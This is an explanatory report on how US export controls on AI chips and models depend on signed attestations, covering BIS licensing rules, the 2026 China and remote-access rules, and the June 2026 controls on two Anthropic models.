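# Verifying the conditions on exports of AI chips and models

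## How export licences come to depend on signed statements

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technology may leave a country, who may receive them and for what use. The United States applies them to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, mainly to keep the most powerful ones away from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses. In January 2025 BIS extended the controls to the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. It removed that control in November 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight reports in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

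Exporters need permission to send many AI chips abroad. That permission depends on where the chips will end up, who will own them and what they will compute, none of which officials in Washington can observe directly. BIS learns much of this from attestations, which are signed statements that something is true or will be done. People who work on the controls disagree about how far to trust these statements. Some would rely on them and punish false ones heavily. Others would add human inspectors or use the chips themselves to verify their location, and some would refuse any export whose conditions nobody can check.

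### What a licence permits

Under an outright ban, a buyer's promises make no difference. A licence requirement forbids the sale only until BIS approves it, so officials have to judge who the buyer is and what it plans to do.

Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes how BIS reviewed licence applications for advanced chips that year. BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports to Macau and to Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). It applied a presumption of approval to exports to the other countries on its list, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, but an applicant can still try to overcome it.

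BIS's *Part 750* sets out the licensing procedure under the EAR. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review an application, and each recommends approval, approval with conditions, or denial. BIS must decide within 90 days or send the case to the President, though several kinds of delay do not count towards the limit. A licence normally lasts four years and covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it does not permit resale of the goods unless the exporter asked for that permission.

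A licence condition is a further requirement that someone must meet for the licence to be issued or stay valid, such as a duty on the recipient to send reports. Conditions let officials approve a sale they would otherwise refuse, but many concern what happens once the exporter no longer has the goods.

BIS can consult intelligence about an application, and it can carry out a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is and test the applicant's statements. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account. But BIS still starts from the applicant's own account. Every licence includes a sentence, reproduced in BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs*, stating that the agency granted it in reliance on the applicant's representations.

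### The signatures on one shipment

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders servers built around Nvidia chips. Since 19 November 2026, most such orders have needed a licence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the routes the chips can take. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy through distributors. There are only a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. In the Malaysian example, the chips take the longest route, going from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally the data centre.

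The first signed statements can come before a server is built. Nvidia designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, and other companies package the finished silicon. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a BIS rule from January 2025, set out what foundries and packagers must do to know what they are making and for whom. BIS now presumes that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless an "approved" or "authorized" company attests otherwise, as Arnold & Porter explained in *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). This attestation matters when a less familiar designer wants a foundry to treat its chip as one outside the controls. It matters little to the Malaysian order, because Nvidia's best chips clearly fall under them.

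As the servers move down the chain, each seller runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for. Avellar and Grunewald write that exporters mostly collect documents and information to satisfy themselves that the customer is not a front for a restricted company. The buyer's answers are also attestations, though they go to a seller rather than a government.

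If the server maker is the exporter, it then files the licence application. BIS may ask it to attach a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser (Form BIS-711). The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, here the data centre, and the purchaser buys them from the exporter. Both sign the form. eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires each signatory to be an official with personal knowledge of the facts and the power to control what happens to the goods, and to send a new statement if the facts or intentions change. The buyer ticks a box for the intended use under the words "We certify that the items" on BIS's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*. The signatories also declare the contents true "to the best of our knowledge", in the wording reproduced by Shipping Solutions' *Form BIS-711*.

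The regulation requires this form by default only for certain major military equipment going to countries other than China, which has a separate end-user statement. For anything else, including AI servers, BIS decides case by case whether to ask for it. A reseller in the middle of the chain may give its answers only to the distributor and sign nothing that BIS sees.

If BIS grants the licence with conditions, the exporter must pass them on in writing to the parties they bind. The exporter has to collect a written acknowledgement only if the licence requires it.

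At the port, the exporter or its agent files an electronic record of the parties, the goods, their value and the licence number. BIS's *Part 758* defines this filing as a statement to the US government that the transaction happened as described. The filer is responsible for its accuracy, except where it can show that it reasonably relied on information from others. The exporter also prints a notice on the invoice that the buyer may not resell or transfer the goods without authorisation, but the rule does not require the buyer to sign it. If the foreign buyer arranges the export through its own US agent and takes over in writing the duty to find out whether the goods need a licence, BIS treats the agent as the exporter.

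The last statements come from the data centre's customers, who rent computing power and tell the operator who they are and who owns them. Until recently, these statements hardly concerned the exporter. But under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

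### What a seller has to know

Under the EAR, how far a firm may rely on the statements it receives depends on a standard of fault called "knowledge". This covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

BIS turns this standard into practical advice in its *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. A seller should look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. If it sees none, and no specific rule requires more, it has no duty to verify what the customer has told it and may repeat the customer's statements in its own filings. If it sees a red flag, it must inquire, and it can go ahead with the sale if it finds a good explanation. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or put the facts before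 BIS, because going ahead risks a finding that it knew of the violation.

Most of the examples on the list are ordinary. A customer is reluctant to discuss the end use, has little business background, or turns down installation and training that buyers normally want. A freight forwarder is listed as the final destination. A newer example, directly relevant to AI servers, is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS specifically names advanced computing items as goods for which a seller would typically have that information, which makes an anonymous sale through a distributor harder to excuse.

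BIS also forbids what it calls self-blinding. A company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going, and a policy of avoiding bad news would usually count against it in an enforcement case. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. But these rules do not create a general duty to investigate. A buyer who has prepared a plausible company history and a sensible order may raise no red flags, and a seller who then takes the buyer's word has followed the guidance.

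Exporters can still face large penalties under this standard. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a blog article on export enforcement, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The BIS part rested on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, as well as on what it actually knew. The article treats this as an escalation in enforcement, because the definition it quotes had already been in the EAR since 1996. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" test, which would have covered more sellers, but the old wording is still in force.

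BIS now goes further for data centres than it does in its general guidance. An exporter that wants to show it lacked knowledge needs the data centre's customer-check records, and an operator's inability or refusal to supply enough information is itself a red flag.

### Why liability weakens after resale

Legal responsibility continues after the first sale. Nobody, including foreign firms, may buy, sell, move, finance or service an item knowing that someone has broken or is about to break the EAR in connection with it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they had knowledge that it meant to divert the chips, meaning send them to an unauthorised place, user or use. In practice, each further sale before the diversion makes that knowledge harder to prove.

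The reseller itself is liable, but US authorities may be unable to enforce the law against it. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case needs an indictment and then, usually, an extradition. Tracing chips through a foreign firm requires access to its records and perhaps a visit, and Avellar and Grunewald consider this impractical without formal cooperation from the other government.

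The rules on reliance add to the difficulty. A reseller abroad can lie to a distributor, which repeats the lie to the server maker, which repeats it to BIS. The distributor and the server maker may each have a defence because they relied in good faith on what they were told. US law does cover the reseller, since it forbids false statements made "indirectly through any other person", but investigators still have to find the reseller and prove that it lied.

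### What a false statement risks

The central provision, section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, appears in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. It forbids any false or misleading statement or certification, and any concealment of a material fact, in connection with an export or an export document. BIS's *Part 764* repeats the prohibition in section 764.2(g) of the EAR. Under both texts, a statement continues in effect after it is made, so a company whose statement was true when made must notify BIS in writing at once if it learns that its customer's plans have changed. The test for this duty is what a reasonably prudent person would have understood from the new information, which is stricter than the knowledge standard.

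A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness and can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction for each violation, whichever is greater. The University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* notes that the government generally raises the $300,000 figure each year for inflation. For AI servers, the limit that matters is twice the transaction value, which is $20 million on a $10 million order.

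Besides imposing fines, BIS can revoke licences and bar a company from exporting. A court that convicts someone of breaking the chip controls also orders forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds. BIS can refuse all export rights for up to ten years after a conviction, including one under section 1001 of title 18, the general federal offence of making false statements to the government. A licence obtained through a false statement is void from the day BIS issued it, so the exporter loses its legal authorisation for everything already shipped under it.

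Separate and much smaller penalties apply to the electronic filing at the port. The civil maximum is $10,000 per violation before inflation adjustments, according to CustomsMobile, and ECU's *Penalties Overview* gives a criminal maximum of $10,000 and five years in prison. Whether such penalties deter anyone depends on how likely a liar is to get caught.

### Where the chip is, who has it and what it does

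A statement about an AI chip can concern its location, its user or its use, and one can be true while another is false. Avellar and Grunewald group their proposed checks by these three subjects.

The Malaysian servers could be where the licence says and still belong to a company whose parent is in Beijing. BIS stressed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence for advanced chips even if it takes delivery in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates (National Law Review, 2026). The owner could also be entirely Malaysian and rent the computing power to a Chinese AI developer over the internet. For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The November 2026 rule changed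 that for large amounts of computing power.

The servers' location, ownership and tenants can change at different speeds. Moving a rack of servers takes trucks and export papers, but ownership can change with a share sale, and a data centre can take on a new tenant in an afternoon without touching the hardware. A KYC check before shipment screens the buyer only once, and Avellar and Grunewald caution that it cannot serve as continuing monitoring.

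For each of the three, a statement differs from its supporting evidence, and both differ from a check by someone with no stake in the answer.

| What needs verifying | Statement | Evidence | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The buyer names the data centre | Air waybill, warehouse receipts, list of serial numbers | An inspector visits and reads the serial numbers |
| User | The buyer names its owners and ultimate parent | Company filings, the seller's KYC records | BIS investigates the buyer before granting a licence |
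| Use | The buyer describes what the chips will do | Business records, contracts with cloud customers | An auditor examines how much computing power each customer received, a method not yet in use for export controls |

Evidence is better than a statement alone, but the same party often supplies both. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness because people can forge them and hide behind obscure company structures. They expect such checks to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. BIS has the power to demand and compare these records, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so.

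Even an outside auditor who reviews an exporter's KYC files can confirm only that the exporter asked the right questions and kept the answers. Somebody has to examine the buyer, the building or the computing itself to learn whether the answers were true.

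## What must be certified to export AI chips

Two BIS rules from 2026 contain most of the conditions on AI chip exports. The January rule allows sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 if the exporter supplies nine certifications, which are attestations required in a licence application. The November rule covers chips in other countries, especially chips that Chinese companies use over the internet but don't own.

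### Selling H200-class chips to China

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, but companies still use it to train and run large AI models. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send it to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. A chip's total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power, must be under 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits.

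The rule applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must first bring the chips to the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

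An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter provides the certifications or commits to providing them before export. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not specify which parts or how often. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application.

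Some certifications protect American buyers. The exporter must show, with supporting data, that sales to China will not delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. Both statements depend on what would have happened without the Chinese sales, which is hard for an outsider to establish. The exporter decides which order each batch of chips fills, and an American customer whose order is delayed may never learn why. BIS could ask US customers about delays, but the rule sets up no procedure for this.

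A volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The regulation measures both quantities in total processing performance (TPP), while BIS's introduction to the rule refers to the amount of the product shipped. For a single model of chip, the two methods give the same answer. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. US shipments are counted from the chip's first commercial sale to the date of the application, so the cap rises as domestic sales grow.

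BIS can check the Chinese half of this calculation against the records exporters file at the port. Domestic sales produce no such filings, so the American half comes from the exporter's own books, and the exporter has to rely on its US customers to say where they will use the chips. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, doubted in The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* that the cap was enforceable. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated in the same article that the rule would allow about two million chips like the H200 into China.

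### What the exporter states about the buyer

The remaining conditions mostly concern what happens inside China. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or uses, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It also confirms that no such user or party on BIS's lists of restricted companies will get remote access to the chips. The exporter can check the buyer's name against those lists, but it relies on the buyer to say how the chips will be used.

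Many of the buyers are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and send it to BIS. The exporter must also list the intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, the list would probably include nearly all its customers. But the list is of users intended before the chips arrive, and a cloud company's customers change all the time. Under the general rule on continuing statements, the exporter has to correct the list if it learns of a change, but the January rule doesn't provide any particular way for it to find out.

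If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify, through the buyer if necessary, what will happen to the AI models trained on the chips. The buyer may not transfer the models' weights to a user not named in the application unless BIS agrees, and it may not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These are the hardest of the January conditions to check, because someone can copy a file of weights in minutes without moving a chip. An inspector could find every server in place and still miss a breach.

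The exporter must describe how the buyer secures its premises. BIS's summary of the rule is stricter than the regulation. It says the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", while the regulation requires only a description. The summary also calls the KYC procedures rigorous, but the regulation again requires only that they be described. The rule doesn't require anyone to visit the premises before the chips are exported. BIS has few officers abroad who could do so, and a visit in China needs Beijing's cooperation. Khan expected the government to have trouble enforcing the KYC requirements on Chinese cloud companies.

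### What the laboratory tests

Chip performance is the only thing the January rule requires an outside party to check. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a testing laboratory must certify that the chips match the description in the licence application. The exporter sends this certificate to BIS.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and carry out the tests there. No company from Macau or a D:5 country may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, and it may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory, but BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it names another laboratory. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip. It picks the sample itself, so the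 exporter cannot submit slower chips for testing and ship faster ones.

The rule names four figures that the laboratory must be able to confirm:

- TPP
- total memory bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other devices
- the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip

Each of the four must be at or below the figure in the application. The exporter also has to declare the chip's peak power consumption, which is not one of the four. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release for the rule, describes the testing as verifying "performance and security", but the rule itself mentions no security test.

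These tests would catch an exporter that passed off a more powerful chip as an H200, but they do not show who will own the chip, where it will go after it leaves the laboratory or what it will compute. The rule's strictest check therefore covers something BIS could establish fairly easily without it, since American companies can buy the H200 and BIS could test one itself. The rule relies on descriptions and lists for information about the buyer's conduct in China, which is much harder to observe.

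### Licences and deliveries so far

Export licence records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The applications and approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

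All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. Their licences do not necessarily contradict the certification about military users, because the January rule uses the EAR's definition of a military user and does not mention the Pentagon's list. The committee also found that some of Nvidia's applications named possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. The Commerce Department replied that its January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants, and Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the department had conducted any serious security review.

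Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* recounts that New York Times reporters went to the addresses of two Chinese companies cleared to buy H200s and found empty offices in buildings whose receptionists did not know the companies. Executives of the companies had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. A visit before approval would have raised the question of whether the chips would be diverted, though an empty office does not prove that they would have been.

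Deliveries have lagged far behind approvals. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing also required import licences, which it granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under these licences came in August.

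Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

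Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would equal roughly 89,000 H200s at about $27,000 each, the price Reuters gave in December 2025. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales or one of the figures is wrong. The stored chips also reveal a gap in the January rule, which requires a description of security at the buyer's premises but does not mention warehouses on the way.

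### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. From the early 2020s, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of advanced chips, and many sold the computing power to customers in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this trade. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

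The new section 744.24 of the EAR regulates chip rental through controls on chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it has knowledge that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives or will give companies from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

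A data centre crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP when it rents 760 of Nvidia's H100s to Chinese companies, or 95 servers with eight chips each. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), and 12,000,000 divided by 15,800 is 759.5. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same computing power. BIS had approved about 200 times as many chips for Tencent alone under the January rule.

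WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. BIS's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to one recipient without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The comparison is inexact because the earlier limit applied to yearly shipments, while the new one applies to the computing power that certain customers can use.

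An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether the shares of several Chinese customers at the same site count together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 700 H100s, counting their shares together would put the operator far over the threshold, while counting them separately would keep it under.

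The rule also covers customers who act for someone else. A Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as giving that company access, and so does a firm that provides AI models to a Chinese company. An operator may need to find out who its customers' customers are, and its existing contracts may not give it the right to ask.

### When a data centre withholds information

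An exporter must obtain a foreign data centre's records of its customer checks, which must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls the customers. If the data centre refuses to supply enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes that the exporter has knowledge of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the presumption holds unless the exporter resolves the red flag before going ahead.

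Under the presumption, an exporter can no longer treat a data centre's silence about its tenants as a reason to think that no licence is needed, because that silence is now a sign of a violation. But the presumption does not address false answers. If an operator supplies a customer list that omits its Chinese tenants or names a shell company in their place, it has provided the information, and an exporter who sees nothing wrong with the list has a defence. The rule does not require anyone else to examine the data centre's records.

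A data centre that buys chips lawfully and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies needs a licence, because BIS treats the change as a transfer even though the chips have not moved. This rule binds whoever has the chips, including American operators and operators that took no part in importing them. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this duty in writing.

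Data centres that already had large Chinese customers must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to keep those customers. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide on an application. The transition period is also 90 days, so an operator that applied on the first day might still be waiting when it ends.

BIS also maintains that some of this business was already illegal. Since 2023 the EAR has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The agency now reads those words as covering a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it urges companies to report their own past violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the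 new rule. The agency had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A successful court challenge could remove some of the duties on data centres, and with them the reason to collect customer records.

Within days, the rule led Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI developer, to cancel a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300 chips, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

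### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify. Online shops and social media companies run recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a security threat than other AI.

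To use the exemption, the supplier files an online report with BIS listing the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier has made. The supplier cannot directly see what software the customer runs, so it relies on what the customer declares. The same chip can rank videos and train a language model, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does both. The word "exclusively" makes even occasional use for a language model a breach, but detecting one would require access to the customer's computing records, which the exemption does not provide.

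The rule's introduction also appears to conflict with the exemption. Katten cites a passage under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Five more countries

A separate part of the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. For each case, it considers how well the country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Holland & Knight also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

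Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments it makes to them. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned one cannot. The exemption does not apply to section 744.24, so the American company still needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

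The exporter must file its report by the first business day of the month after the transaction. According to National Law Review, it has to give:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date

A parent company's headquarters is one of the easier facts to verify, because company filings and stock exchange records usually show it. The report is less useful for following the chips after delivery. The list of contents does not include serial numbers, which an inspector would need in order to match the chips in a building with those in the report. The exporter also does not have to report later whether the chips are still there.

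### The scheme for trusted data centres

The November rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End-User scheme, under which suppliers could ship chips to a data centre without a separate licence each time once BIS had vetted its operator. In January 2025 BIS had divided the scheme in two. A universal authorisation let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres almost anywhere except in countries under an arms embargo. A national authorisation let companies from other countries not under an arms embargo build at specified locations up to a specified size.

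Both kinds of authorisation set conditions on security and access to the chips and required holders to report to BIS. Holders of the universal authorisation also had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing these changes. The two-part version was therefore never properly tested. A general validated end-user programme, which is not specific to data centres, still exists.

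The main difference from the present system is that the operator did the reporting under the old scheme. The operator has the chips and can count them. Under the November rule, the exporter reports on the sale and collects the operator's customer records. An operator's report on itself is still an attestation, but the operator had a valuable standing authorisation to lose if BIS found the report false. One advantage of the new rule is that the exporter asks who the data centre's customers are before each unlicensed shipment, whereas an advance authorisation may rest on facts that are years old.

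### What chip factories must presume

A Chinese company can also try to have a chip of its own design made abroad. BIS addressed this with the foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025, after TSMC had made dies that ended up with Huawei. Factories had relied on what their customers told them about a chip. The rule replaced that reliance with a presumption that an advanced chip falls under the controls.

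BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption in the original rule: through an approved designer, an authorised designer that meets listed criteria, or an approved packaging company. BIS vets approved companies before it lists them. The third route depends on the packager's attestation about the finished chip. The packager is well placed to make one because it handles the silicon, but it also earns money from the order.

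The November rule narrowed these routes. A designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a D:5 country, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain others must now generally be approved or authorised itself, rather than rely on an attestation from the factory or packager. The change also affects designers in friendly countries such as Israel, whose firms cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, citing the Financial Times.

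### Who signs and who checks

BIS can investigate any of the statements in these rules. The table lists the checks that the rules themselves provide for.

| Condition | Who signs | Who checks | Is the check independent of the signer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2026 rule: sales to China** | | | |
| No harm to US supply or foundry capacity | Exporter | BIS reviews the exporter's data | Partly: the data come from the signer |
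| 50% volume cap | Exporter | BIS, which can compare exports with port filings | Partly: US sales figures come from the signer |
| No military use or user | Exporter, relying on the buyer | BIS and other agencies review the application | Yes before the licence; no set check afterwards |
| Buyer's KYC procedures | Exporter, passing on the buyer's description | BIS reads the description | No set check that the buyer follows them |
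| List of remote users | Exporter, using the buyer's information | BIS can screen the names | Partly: nobody has to look for missing names |
| Limits on sharing trained models | Exporter, relying on the buyer | Exporter, through the buyer | No |
| Physical security | Exporter | BIS reads the description | No required visit |
| Chip performance | Exporter | US laboratory tests a sample | Yes |
| **November 2026 rule: chips elsewhere** | | | |
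| No more than 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese and other restricted customers | Data centre, in its customer records | Exporter; BIS if it asks for the records | No: the exporter profits from the sale |
| US-headquartered recipient in the five countries | Exporter, in a monthly report | BIS, which can consult company filings | Yes for ownership; no set check on the chips |
| Recommender system only | Supplier, relying on the customer | Supplier | No |
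| **Foundry due-diligence rule** | | | |
| Chip is not a restricted data-centre chip | Approved or authorised designer, or in some cases the factory or packager | BIS vets approved companies in advance | Yes for the company; no set check on each chip |

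## What Anthropic promised when its models needed an export licence

In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, after the models' developer, Anthropic, made several security promises. Like many of the conditions on chip sales to China, some of these promises concern conduct that officials cannot easily observe. But unlike exported chips, the models stay on servers, and customers abroad use them by sending requests over the internet and getting answers back.

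Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying system, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work.

### The letter of 12 June

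At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without publishing a rule. It has used them fairly often for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but Anthropic's letter covered every foreigner in the world.

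Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, it had about 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. He gave no evidence for this in the letter. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to this news, saying the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin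 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It considered the finding minor because other public models could do the same things. It said the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test the safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

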